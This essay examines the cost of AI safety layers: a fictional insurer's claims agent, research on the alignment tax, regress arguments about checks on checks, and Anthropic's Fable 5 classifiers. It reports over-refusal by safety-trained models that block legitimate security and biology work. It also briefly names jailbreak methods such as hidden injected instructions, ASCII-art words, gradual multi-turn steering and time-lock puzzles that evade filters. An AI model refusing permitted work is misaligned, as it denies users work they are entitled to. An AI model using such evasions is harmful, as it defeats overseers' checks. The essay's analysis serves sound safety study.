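# Reflexive regress in AI safety: when guardrails, testing and oversight use up the capacity of a deployed system

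## Safety layers and the capacity they draw on

Organisations seldom let an AI model deal with customers or company systems without safety layers. These include filters on inputs and outputs, rules on what the system may do, human approval of its decisions, tests before release and records afterwards. Every layer either uses computing power, time or staff that could have gone to the system's task, or stops some legitimate requests by mistake, or both. One worry is that the layers can take up more and more capacity, partly because organisations add checks on their own checks, until they crowd out the work the system is meant to do.

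### One claim through the layers

Suppose an insurer uses an AI agent, a language model that can act through software tools, to settle household claims. The insurer and its figures are fictional. A customer writes that a storm tore tiles off her roof, attaches photographs and a roofer's invoice for £1,850, and asks for the money.

Her message first passes through an input filter, typically a small classifier model that checks for text planted to manipulate the agent, such as a hidden instruction in the invoice to approve any sum. The filter uses a little computing power and adds latency, the time between a request and its answer or action. It can also wrongly flag legitimate requests, which is easier to overlook. A letter about arson shares much of its vocabulary with a request for help committing arson, so the filter may flag the victim's letter. This is a false alarm, which means treating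 a harmless request or action as harmful. The claim may then stop, or the system may automatically reroute it to a less capable model, which is called a fallback.

The model itself compares the claim with the policy and drafts a decision, which is the work the insurer is paying for. Safety training can interfere with this work too. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and the models sometimes decline harmless ones. The insurer cannot fix this over-refusal by loosening a filter, because the refusal comes from the model.

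An output filter then checks the draft for other customers' personal data and for promises that the policy does not support. This uses more computing power, and the customer sees nothing until the filter has finished. A tool-permission check compares the amount, the bank account and the claim number with fixed rules before any money moves. This check needs very little computing power and reduces capacity mainly by stopping legitimate payments that fall outside the rules, such as one to a customer who changed banks last week.

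Since the sum is above £1,000, a claims handler must approve it. That takes her a few minutes, but the claim may wait much longer until she is free. Logging uses some storage to record every step so that people can reconstruct what happened. Months later, an auditor checks a sample of settled claims for errors that everyone missed. The audit takes staff time but doesn't delay customers.

The input filter, output filter and permission check are guardrails, meaning filters, classifiers or rules around a model that can block, alter or reroute a request, an answer or an action. *Protect* (Avinash, Pareek and Hada, 2025) places guardrails at the same points, on inputs, outputs and agents' actions, and lists the delay from chaining several checks together among the faults of existing products. Avinash, Pareek and Hada work for FutureAGI, which presents its own guardrail model as fast, so this criticism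 serves the company's interests. Still, delays do add up when checks run one after another.

Testing takes up resources before the first claim arrives. The insurer will want an evaluation (a structured test of what the system can do or how it behaves) and will probably repeat it after release. It may also pay for red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make the system misbehave, perhaps by submitting forged invoices.

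### Overhead and crowding out

Delivered capacity is the useful work that a deployed system completes per unit of time or money, with all its safety layers switched on. For the insurer, that is the number of claims the agent settles in a day on a fixed budget. Safety overhead is the computing power, time, money and staff that go into the layers, plus the legitimate work they stop. Crowding out is narrower: it is safety overhead that lowers delivered capacity by more than the losses it prevents are worth. Let C₀ be capacity without a layer, C₁ capacity with it, v the value of one completed task, and L the losses the layer prevents over the same period. The layer crowds out useful work when

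v × (C₀ − C₁) > L

In this example, the insurer has £6,000 a day to spend on the agent and receives more claims than the agent can process. Staff handle any claim the agent does not finish, at a cost of £12 per claim from another budget, so v is £12. Without safety layers, the agent costs £5 per claim. The layers add £1 per claim, mostly for approvers' time, and stop 2% of legitimate claims. They also prevent four wrongful payments a day, averaging £1,500 each. The last column of the table includes a second human reviewer, who costs another £1 per claim and catches one more wrongful payment every two days.

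| | No safety layers | With layers | With a second reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost per claim | £5 | £6 | £7 |
| Claims the budget covers in a day | 1,200 | 1,000 | 857 |
| Legitimate claims stopped | 0 | 20 | 17 |
| Delivered capacity (claims a day) | 1,200 | 980 | 840 |
| Value of lost capacity | none | £2,640 | £4,320 |
| Losses prevented | none | £6,000 | £6,750 |

The original layers use capacity that could process 220 claims a day, worth £2,640, and save the insurer £6,000, so their overhead is substantial but doesn't amount to crowding out. The second reviewer does cause crowding out, because it uses capacity for another 140 claims, worth £1,680, and saves only £750. The whole arrangement is still better than having no layers, so an insurer that compared only the first and last columns would keep the reviewer.

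The left-hand column may not describe a real option, since a regulator or a cautious board might never let the insurer launch an agent without safeguards. Also, some overhead barely reduces capacity. A filter that adds half a second to a claim makes no difference if the roofer took three days to send the invoice. The same delay could matter a great deal where tempo is important, as it is for software that defends a network against an automated attack. Tempo is how fast a system completes cycles of observing, deciding and acting, relative to the events or opponents it must keep up with.

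Reflexive regress is growth in safety overhead that happens because people think each check needs a further check. The term is a descriptive label with no established literature behind it. Suppose an insurer adds a second reviewer because a manager asked who was checking the first. A year later, somebody proposes a model to score both reviewers, and then a testing programme for that model. Overhead that grows because the insurer has more claims, or because forgers have found a new trick, is not reflexive regress.

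Checks on checks can be worth the capacity they use if each one catches errors that the others miss. They work poorly when several checks miss an error for the same reason. If the agent and the scoring model both accept a well-forged invoice because neither has access to the roofer's own records, a third model working from the same documents will probably accept it too.

### The alignment tax

All these layers sit outside the model. The alignment tax is the capability lost, or the extra cost incurred, when a developer makes the model itself safer, usually through training. Figures for the tax therefore do not measure the overhead of filters and approvals, although writers use words like "penalty" and "cost" for both. An insurer that rents a model inherits whatever tax its developer incurred and cannot remove it.

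In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at the AI developer Anthropic described the alignment tax as a general concern and tested a mild case of it. They added fourteen sample conversations with a polite, helpful assistant to the prompts of language models of various sizes and measured performance with and without them. On two tests of Python programming, the small models did worse with the conversations, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) did better. On Lambada, a test of word prediction, models of all sizes did slightly worse. They titled the discussion "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses" and cautioned that heavier interventions might still reduce performance.

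A few months later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested a heavier intervention in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on human ratings of its answers, and it then did worse on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Mixing in updates from the original training text greatly reduced the losses without making raters like the answers less. The raters also preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned one with 175 billion. The training therefore lowered some benchmark scores but made the model more useful to the people judging it, and whether the net effect should be called a tax depends on whether benchmark scores or raters' judgments are the measure of the model's work. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning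 with Large Language Models* (2025), later research found similar losses, and a slight drawback remained after mitigation.

Much larger losses appeared in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) further trained the open reasoning model s1.1-32B on 1,000 safety examples. One set of examples, DirectRefusal, paired harmful questions with a short, fixed line of thought and a refusal. After this training, the share of harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 0.8%, but average accuracy on three mathematics and science benchmarks fell from 63.4% to 32.5%. The ordinary model from which s1.1 descends scored 40.8%, so the safety training more than erased the gain from reasoning training. SafeChain, a set with long reasoned responses, reduced accuracy only to 56.3% and harmful answers only to 30.8%. On another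 model, LIMO32B, SafeChain lowered accuracy on a graduate-level science test by eight points without reducing harmful answers, which rose slightly from 29.5% to 30.5%.

Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. Their evidence for this was fairly narrow, since they tested only supervised training to imitate examples, on three models derived from the same base model.

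Research in 2026 confirmed the effect but cast doubt on the claim that it is "unavoidable". In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that DirectRefusal training reduced the accuracy of a smaller relative of s1.1 from 57.8% to 18.5%. When the model rephrased the safety examples in its own words before being trained on them, accuracy fell only to 48.7%, and the average safety score was 96.3% instead of 99.5%. The researchers suggest that examples written by a person or another model pull the trained model away from its own patterns of reasoning. This may not fully explain the effect, since rephrasing a different dataset, STAR-1, recovered only 3.4 of the 17 points lost. The study is also not an independent replication, because it shares an author with the 2025 paper.

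In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) accept the mismatch in the data as one cause. They also blame ordinary supervised training for giving every token (word fragment) equal weight, which disturbs a lot of text that has no bearing on whether the model complies. When they compared a model with a copy of itself that had safety instructions, the two diverged most over the first ten tokens of a response, and the gap faded after about thirty. Correcting the model on its own responses gave a better balance of safety and reasoning on five small models. *Beyond SFT* (2025) also blames supervised training, and reports gains in both safety and reasoning from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses instead of having it copy them.

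In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the boldest claim, that their method effectively eliminates the tax. They define the tax as max(0, J₀ − J₁), where J₀ and J₁ are the model's average reasoning scores before and after safety training. At each training step, they compute one update that would improve safety and another that would improve reasoning. Where the two conflict, they remove the part of the safety update that works against reasoning. Average scores went from 45.9 to 47.4 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, from 65.5 to 64.8 at 7 billion, and from 73.4 to 73.8 at 14 billion. The tax on average scores was close to zero, though the 7-billion-parameter model lost six points on one of the coding tests.

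The formula leaves out refusals of harmless requests, so a model can show no tax by this definition and still finish less work. Sun and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% of harmless test requests before training and 22.3% after it, even with a component meant to limit over-refusal. Without that component it refused 47.7%, and the matching safety scores suggest that the reasoning results above come from this version. The test requests deliberately resemble harmful ones, so an insurer should expect far fewer refusals in its ordinary correspondence.

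Safety training can also make a model less helpful when it does answer. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared four models of 27 to 72 billion parameters with copies stripped of their refusal behaviour. Another model judged which answer to a harmless but sensitive-looking request was more helpful. The stripped copies generally won more often in the five other languages tested than in English. On two of the three test sets, the difference in refusals explained little of this, because the original models answered but often gave less usable detail. The stripped copies are only a stand-in for models that never had safety training, but the finding would matter to an insurer whose customers write in Korean or Arabic.

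Overall, the results favour the recommendation in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, to measure safety and usefulness together rather than assume that a loss is unavoidable. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the tax as partly recoverable and sometimes negative. Its experiments also suggest that safety uses more capacity than the tax measures, since evaluation took 45 to 71% of the computing time for models with 3 billion parameters or more. Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models that researchers can retrain. A company that rents a closed model cannot run the before-and-after comparison and has to judge the result by the work that gets done.

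### Obstacle or precondition

People who run these systems disagree about what gets in the way. Cisco Talos, the threat-research group of the networking company Cisco, argued in 2026 that guardrails built for the general public impose a "safety penalty" on security teams. When a model refuses to take malware apart, the analyst has to do it by hand, while the attacker loses no time. Others blame a lack of governance, meaning the policies, approvals and records a company uses to control its AI. In ITPro's *The hidden cost of AI is now governance*, Enza Iannopollo of the research firm Forrester says that "in most cases lack of governance is the road blocker", and David Menninger of the advisory firm ISG says that controls added late can delay a project by months. Cisco sells security and the analysts' firms sell advice, and neither side offers a measurement of the net effect. The two sides partly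 agree, since Talos grants that guardrails make sense in normal business use and Iannopollo says that heavy controls suit some uses of AI but not most. A third possible position is that the answer depends on how a company designs its layers and what a mistake would cost. The insurer, for example, might require a second reviewer for a £50,000 fire claim but not for a broken window.

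## Does every check need another check?

An insurer that requires a second reviewer for a large fire claim, but not for a broken window, has decided that some mistakes aren't worth looking for. According to the regress argument, no organisation can defend such a decision, because whatever it leaves unchecked may be wrong. The argument runs as follows:

1. Every check can make mistakes.
2. An organisation must not leave a possible mistake unexamined.
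3. Examining a check takes another check, which can also make mistakes.
4. Every check costs something.
5. Therefore the cost of checking has no limit.

People who advise companies on AI reason this way, at least for a step or two. In *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, Burt, Maietta and Posniewski, who all work for the vendor Luminos.AI, write that the guardrails technical teams rely on too much "need guardrails themselves". They argue that guardrails have to be cheap and fast because they run every time someone uses the system, and that they miss problems such as plausible but inaccurate financial guidance. They recommend adding testing, red-teaming and monitoring, but don't discuss who would check the testers' work.

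The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* explains that an infinite regress can count against a position either because the regress is itself a fault or because it exposes another one. The regress of checks is the second kind, since no company will ever employ an infinite series of reviewers. The fault it exposes is the rule that no possible mistake may go unexamined. Nobody can follow that rule on any budget, and a company that tries will always have a reason to add another layer of checks.

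### Can any check be perfect?

Everyday experience supports the idea that every check can err, and some researchers have tried to prove it. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026), published in IEEE Security & Privacy, extends a theorem of mathematical logic to AI guardrails. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Vassilev is a senior scientist, announced the result in June 2026 as a proof that no fixed set of guardrails withstands every adversarial prompt (an input written to get past the guardrails).

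The theorem is Kurt Gödel's, and it shows that any finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved. In the preprint, Vassilev (2025) uses a later version by Gregory Chaitin. Let Γ be the set of prompts that a company's policy deems unacceptable and blocks. Γ is infinite, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by putting a harmless sentence in front of it. A checker is a program that accepts a statement when it receives a valid proof of it. For some large number n, consider this statement about a prompt x in Γ:

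T = "every program that outputs x is longer than n"

Only finitely many programs have length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt, so T must be true of infinitely many prompts in Γ. Now imagine a program that goes through every prompt in Γ and every possible proof, and outputs the first x for which the checker accepts a proof of T. The only part of this program that grows with n is the number n itself, which takes about log₂ n binary digits to write down, so the program is shorter than n when n is large. If it ever output such an x, it would contradict the proof that no program that short can output x. So the search never ends, and the checker can't confirm T for any prompt, even though T is true of infinitely many.

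This shows that there are truths about prompts that no checker can establish, but it doesn't show that a harmful prompt gets through. T is about how far a program can compress a prompt, and a filter doesn't need to know that. The policy also already blocks these prompts, by the definition of Γ. Vassilev infers from the theorem that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but doesn't prove that step. The claim can't be true without some further condition, because a filter that rejected every prompt, though useless, would let no adversarial prompt through.

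His version for real systems, which limit the length of a prompt, has another gap. If short programs can output every forbidden prompt, T is false. Vassilev counts this case as satisfying the theorem because the checker doesn't accept T, but a checker isn't weak because it fails to prove a false statement.

The conclusion is still probably right, for practical reasons that Vassilev also gives. Someone who asks how people break bank encryption may want history, an academic discussion or instructions for an attack, and the wording may not make clear which. Attackers have spelled out forbidden words in pictures made of keyboard characters, and have gradually led models towards a forbidden subject over a long conversation. Vassilev also cites a large public competition in which prompt attacks against AI agents succeeded almost every time.

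*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies similar logic to successive levels of checks. Its proofs concern a hypothetical system with unbounded learning and draw on classical theorems about what no algorithm can decide. If a more capable supervisor verifies the system, and a still more capable one verifies the supervisor, the same obstacle returns at every level. This is a reason not to keep adding levels, though it may seem to support the regress argument. If no level can give a guarantee, a company that adds levels in search of one is wasting its money. Another level is worth adding only if it catches enough additional mistakes to justify its cost.

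### Endless spending or maintenance

Vassilev recommends that organisations search constantly for new adversarial prompts, update their guardrails against the ones they find, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. He told NIST that the aim is to make finding new attacks cost more than attackers can spend.

This is maintenance with a target. It continues for as long as the system runs, but it need not take a larger share of the budget each year. If the insurer spends £100,000 a year on it, the total reaches £1 million after ten years, but the overhead on each claim stays the same. The regress argument holds only if the cost of checking a fixed amount of work grows without limit, and Vassilev's result doesn't imply that. Preparing for failure can even replace some checking. If the insurer caps the sum that its agent can pay without approval, a missed forgery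 costs less, even though the cap doesn't help detect forgeries.

Spending could still rise if attacks became easier. Vassilev says that unknown flaws in conventional software have often taken the resources of a state to find and exploit, whereas ordinary language gives attackers practically limitless ways to disguise a request. An insurer whose opponents acquire better tools may have to spend more just to keep its losses level, but this increase would be a response to a changed threat rather than a regress. Vassilev concedes that the programme "may be expensive" but gives no figures, so we can't tell from his argument whether a particular company could afford to reach the target.

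### What the layers cost

Even if every check needed another and every check cost something, the total would not have to be unlimited, because an endless series of amounts can have a finite sum. Suppose the agent costs £5 per claim and each layer of checking costs 25% of the layer directly beneath it. The first layer costs £1.25, the next 31p and the one after that 8p. If r is the ratio between one layer and the next, the total cost of checking, as a share of the original work, is

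r + r² + r³ + … = r / (1 − r)

When r is 0.25, this comes to one third. However many layers the insurer adds, it will pay no more than £6.67 per claim.

The outcome is very different if each layer re-examines everything beneath it. An auditor might rework the claim from the start, repeat the filter's tests and reread the reviewer's notes. If each layer adds a fraction r of all the work below it, k layers multiply the original work by (1 + r)ᵏ. When r is 25%, five layers multiply it by about 3.05.

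| Layers of checking | Cost per claim if each layer checks only the one beneath | Cost per claim if each layer re-examines everything beneath |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | £5.00 | £5.00 |
| 1 | £6.25 | £6.25 |
| 2 | £6.56 | £7.81 |
| 3 | £6.64 | £9.77 |
| 5 | £6.67 | £15.26 |
| 10 | £6.67 | £46.57 |

So the conclusion of the regress argument depends on whether higher layers of review cost less than lower ones. They do when reviewers look only at samples or disputed cases, but not when each reviewer starts again with the full file. If every layer cost as much as the original work, five layers would add £25 to a claim that cost £5 to process.

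A reliable check may sometimes need a lot of computation. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) contains a theorem about filters that read a prompt before the model does. The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are messages that anyone can open, but only after a set amount of computation. An attacker could hide a harmful request in one. The model has enough computing time to open it, but a much faster filter does not, so the filter can't distinguish the attack from an innocent prompt. The theorem applies only to filters that accept innocent prompts with high probability, which excludes a filter that rejects everything.

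If every filter had to meet that standard, each would need nearly as much compute as its model, and r would be close to 1 at the first layer. But the theorem proves only that some models are vulnerable to this attack, and according to the paper, the model in its construction may behave in contrived ways. A filter that uses a small fraction of the compute the insurer's agent uses could still stop most attacks, though the insurer couldn't rely on it to stop all of them.

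### What the layers catch

Now suppose that each check misses 10% of harmful cases. If the misses were unrelated, two checks would together miss 1% and three would miss 0.1%. But assume that half of each check's misses belong to a shared blind spot, meaning cases that all the checks miss for the same reason, such as the 5% of forged invoices that look perfect on paper. Each check also misses 5 of every 95 remaining forgeries, independently of the others. The share that gets past k checks is

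m(k) = 5% + 95% × (5/95)ᵏ

| Number of checks | Forgeries missed if misses are unrelated | Forgeries missed with the shared blind spot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.0% |

Out of 1,000 forged invoices, the first check catches 900, the second catches another 47, and the third catches two or three. Each check catches about one nineteenth as many as the one before. If the checks all cost the same, a missed forgery has to do about nineteen times as much damage to justify a third check as to justify a second.

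A less accurate check of a different kind would help much more. Suppose a clerk telephones the roofer, and the call misses 30% of forgeries, perhaps because the number on the invoice belongs to the forger's friend. If these misses have nothing to do with how good the documents look, adding the call to two document checks reduces the share of forgeries missed from 5.3% to 1.6%. But the call alone misses three times as many forgeries as a document check, so a manager who compared only the accuracy of the individual checks would wrongly choose another document check.

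The insurer can't calculate the size of the blind spot from the accuracy of each check. It would have to study forgeries that were discovered in some other way. If it assumed that the misses were unrelated, it would expect one forgery in 1,000 to pass three checks, but in this example 50 would.

Checks also don't have to form a hierarchy, which weakens the premise that each needs a further check. A customer whose valid claim the insurer refuses has good reason to complain, and her complaint tests the filter, the agent and the reviewer together, without any of them examining the others. Complaints don't catch forged claims, since a forger who receives the money won't report the mistake.

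### When to stop

The weakest premise is that no possible mistake may be left unexamined. Economists and philosophers have dealt with much the same demand in work on bounded rationality, the study of how people with limited time and knowledge make decisions. Lipman's *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991) opens with a puzzle that Leonard Savage posed in 1967, in which someone bets on a remote digit of π. Under standard decision theory, she should act on everything that follows logically from what she knows, so she should calculate the digit even if the calculation costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking without creating a paradox.

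Deciding whether to think also takes thought. Before choosing a way of deciding, people could deliberate about which way to choose, and before that about how to deliberate. In practice, they stop somewhere. In *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014), Lin describes the problem as explaining what would make stopping rational.

Computer scientists have approached this question through metareasoning, or reasoning about how to use one's own computing time. Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026), in *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, credit Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald with early work on it, published in 1989 and 1991. The basic rule is to continue computing only while the expected gain outweighs the computing time used.

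An example from Lipman illustrates the rule. A person can take $100 or an unknown sum, which is nothing if a given 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. Lipman gives no probabilities, so suppose she considers the two outcomes equally likely. Without testing the number, each choice is worth $100 to her on average. If she knew whether the number was prime, she would take the $200 half the time and the $100 the other half, for an average of $150. Knowing is therefore worth $50 to her, and she should test the number only if the test costs less than that.

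The $50 also limits what she should spend on everything above the test, such as a book about which test to use or advice on which book to buy. Together, these levels can't be worth more than $50, because the most they can do is lead her to the right choice. She can know this without evaluating each level.

The same reasoning limits how much further checks can be worth to the insurer. Suppose one claim in 200 is a forgery for £1,500. Two checks with the miss rates above leave an expected loss of 39p per claim, so all further checking, on however many levels, is worth at most that much. Further document checks are worth at most 2p per claim, since they can't catch forgeries in the blind spot.

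The ceiling depends on the insurer's estimates, so if its estimate of the miss rate is ten times too low, the ceiling will be too. Some failures also cost far more than £1,500. If the agent could empty the company's bank account, the remaining risk might justify several more layers of checks, and the insurer would have little experience to help it estimate that risk. The rule is therefore not a reason to limit checks when the stakes are very high.

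Lipman was trying to answer a more abstract question. Economists often explain imperfect choices by supposing that people pick the best decision procedure available, given the cost of thinking. But if finding the best action is too hard, why assume that someone can find the best procedure? He starts with a set of possible actions, adds the ways of deciding among them, then adds the ways of deciding among those, and so on. He wants to know whether this expansion ever stops producing anything new, which means finding a set of options O such that

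O = D(U(O))

Here U(O) is the person's uncertainty about the options in O, and D lists her options for resolving that uncertainty. Lipman proves that such a set exists. Levels 1, 2, 3 and so on don't generally reach it, even if the series runs for ever, so the construction has to continue through levels that come after all the finite ones.

A theorist can therefore consistently describe someone as choosing the best procedure she perceives, even though she can't work out the best action. Lipman assumes that people always choose what looks best to them, however mistaken they may be. The endless series is part of the theorist's description, and Lipman doesn't claim that the person has to think through it. He also doesn't assume that thinking ends, since his model allows procedures that never stop computing. The proof helps answer the charge that stopping is incoherent, but an insurer could not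 use it to choose between two reviewers and three.

Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, doubts that models like Lipman's describe a problem anyone faces. He argues that the effort of deliberating rises rapidly with each higher level, while the benefits of the added complexity soon diminish. If checks on AI systems follow this pattern, adding many layers would use even more resources than the table above suggests. But a company that weighed those resources against the benefits would stop before adding the most demanding layers.

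Thorstad also gives a good reason to reject the ban on unexamined mistakes. He discusses a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. They could avoid all such slips by never trusting a quick judgement, but then they would have to work everything out laboriously, even the many things that quick judgement gets right. Sensible control therefore accepts some risk of trusting a bad judgement and some risk of overriding a good one, so an occasional slip isn't evidence of poor control. Similarly, one forged invoice that gets through doesn't show that the insurer needs another layer. The insurer would need to know how often forgeries get through.

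Estimating the gain from another check can be hard, and some people use a simpler rule. Thorstad describes satisficing, in which someone sets a standard in advance and takes the first option that meets it, such as a hotel room under $150 within five miles of a conference. If the insurer decided to add checks until they missed fewer than 6% of forgeries, it would stop at two. The rule is easy to apply, but it ignores anything the standard leaves out, so the insurer would never consider the telephone call that reduces the misses to 1.6%.

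For AI systems that revise their own work, Ji and colleagues formally define the stopping point as the first step at which the output is sufficient for the task under the relevant constraints. This definition leaves open the hardest part, which is deciding what counts as sufficient and how the system can detect it.

### Checking an AI judge

Companies face a small version of the regress when they use one language model to grade the work of another. Suppose the insurer has an AI judge that reads the agent's decisions and flags the ones that look wrong. The judge can err too, so claims handlers label a random sample of 500 decisions without seeing its verdicts, and the insurer compares the two. The results are fictional:

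| | Judge flags the decision | Judge approves the decision | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handlers find an error | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Handlers find no error | 18 | 432 | 450 |

The judge and the handlers agree on 477 of the 500 decisions, or 95.4%, but a judge that approved everything would agree with them 90% of the time and catch no errors. The insurer learns more from measuring the two kinds of mistake separately. The judge misses 10% of the errors and wrongly flags 4% of the sound decisions.

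These figures are rough. With only 50 errors in the sample, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 21%, and halving that range would take about four times as many labels. At £12 per claim, the original 500 labels cost £6,000, which is one day's budget for the agent. Repeating the exercise every quarter would cost about 1% of what the insurer spends on the agent. The cost also doesn't rise with the number of claims, because the insurer can apply the results of one round to every decision the judge grades until the agent, the judge or the mix of claims changes. This is a large part of why a check on a check can be so much cheaper than the check itself.

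The handlers also make mistakes, and even a low error rate can distort the results. Suppose they find all 50 real errors but also wrongly mark 2% of the 450 sound decisions, or 9, as errors. A perfect judge would approve those 9, so it would appear to miss 9 of 59 errors, or 15%. If the insurer adjusted the judge to agree more closely with the handlers, it would make a perfect judge worse. Handlers may also change their standards as they go. A handler who sees her first doctored photograph at claim 300 might have labelled the first 299 differently had she seen it earlier.

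Under the regress argument, the insurer should check the handlers, then check whoever checks them. The insurer can do this without repeating all the work. After the first round, which costs £6,000, a second handler rereads only the 23 decisions on which the judge and the first handlers disagree, for £276. If the two handlers still disagree about three of them, a supervisor settles those for perhaps another £36, and no disputes remain.

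This procedure can't find mistakes that the judge and the handlers share. If both accept a well-forged invoice, the decision ends up among the 432 that everyone approved, and nobody looks at it again. Rereading them would cost £5,184 and would probably produce the same answers from the same documents. The insurer would do better to mix convincing forgeries of its own with the real claims. It would know the right answers for those without trusting anyone's labels, though only for the kinds of forgery its staff could think of.

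## Legitimate work that guardrails block or downgrade

One in ten decisions in the insurer's sample contained an error, so most of the AI judge's flags were correct (45 of 63). Attempts to misuse an AI system are usually much rarer, so a guardrail can be more accurate than the judge and still block far more harmless requests than harmful ones.

### Rare harm and false alarms

Suppose a company's system receives 100,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. Its filter detects 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The filter stops 9 harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. If p is the share of requests that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is

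p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Better detection hardly changes the result. A filter that caught all 10 harmful requests would still raise about 1,000 false alarms. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one harmless request in 11,000.

The filter may still be worth having despite its false alarms. If each wrongly blocked request was worth £12, like the insurer's claims, the false alarms cost £12,000. The filter is then worth having if the nine harmful requests would have done more than £1,333 of damage each on average, which is plausible for a fraudulent bank transfer but not for a rude poem. If flagged requests fall back to a weaker model whose answers are worth £9 each, the false alarms cost only £3,000 and the break-even damage drops to £333 per harmful request. This assumes that the weaker model gives no useful help with the harmful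 requests.

A filter of this kind usually scores each request, and the developer chooses the score at which blocking starts. If a stricter setting caught the tenth harmful request but raised the false-alarm rate to 5%, the company would lose another 4,000 harmless requests, worth £48,000. The stricter setting would be sensible if the tenth request was for help with a biological weapon, but absurd if it came with a forged invoice for £1,500.

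False alarms also accumulate. If five filters each wrongly flag 1% of harmless requests, and their errors are independent, together they block 4.9% of those requests (1 − 0.99⁵). If all five flagged the same requests, they would block only 1%. Checks of different kinds catch more harm because they share fewer blind spots, but they probably also make different mistakes about harmless requests, so an insurer that varies its checks should expect more false alarms.

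Agents are especially prone to false stops because a guardrail may check every step of a task. With a 0.5% chance of a false stop at each step, a guardrail interrupts 22% of harmless 50-step tasks (1 − 0.995⁵⁰) and 63% of harmless 200-step tasks. To keep interruptions of 50-step tasks below 5%, the developer would have to reduce the false-stop rate to about 0.1% per step.

These figures depend on the steps being independent, but steps in the same task tend to share a subject. Suppose that 2% of tasks concern software security, that each step of those tasks has a 25% chance of a false stop, and that the guardrail never interrupts other tasks. The average is still 0.5% per step, but the guardrail now interrupts almost every security task and only about 2% of tasks overall.

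### Claude Fable 5 and its classifiers

The best-documented recent case is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June 2026. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few vetted partners. Separate classifier models screen requests to Fable 5 for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) adds a fourth subject, the development of frontier AI models.

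When a classifier flags a request in one of Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Companies that use Fable 5 through its programming interface (API) receive a refusal unless they have set up the fallback themselves.

After a single flag, a conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, according to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. The classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model reads. A claims handler who asked Fable 5 to summarise a file could therefore be moved to the weaker model because of a toxicology report on page 40.

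Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes both correct and mistaken flags, and a session may contain one request or a hundred, so it isn't a false-alarm rate. Harmless work can also be blocked without a classifier mistake, because Anthropic chose to send most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the model's classifiers also block requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being harmful. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

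Anthropic gave two reasons for starting with such broad classifiers, most fully in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). First, misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and dangerous requests can look like ordinary research. Scientists making a live vaccine, for instance, have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Second, Anthropic says that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including the many people who never ask about biology.

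On this account, the only alternative to an overcautious Fable 5 was not releasing it, and even a large number of false alarms may be better than that. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic also earns money from an earlier release, and outsiders cannot check how long a more precise classifier would have taken.

In cybersecurity, Anthropic later published a list of what the classifiers should and shouldn't stop. It sorts requests into four groups:

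| Group | Examples | Intended treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malicious software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in), writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
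| Benign | Debugging, incident response, taking malware apart | Allow, apart from some false alarms |

Much of the second group is everyday work for security professionals. Anthropic knowingly blocks this work along with attacks because the requests look the same and the difference is whether the requester has permission. The fourth group includes the malware analysis that Cisco Talos complained guardrails were obstructing, so Anthropic and its critics agree on how a classifier should treat it.

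In practice, the classifiers also stopped some of this benign work. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the security training organization SANS Institute, told the security publication CSO that Fable 5 had rerouted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. This is one expert's experience from early testing, but responders at the AI model-sharing site Hugging Face also had requests refused during an attack in July 2026.

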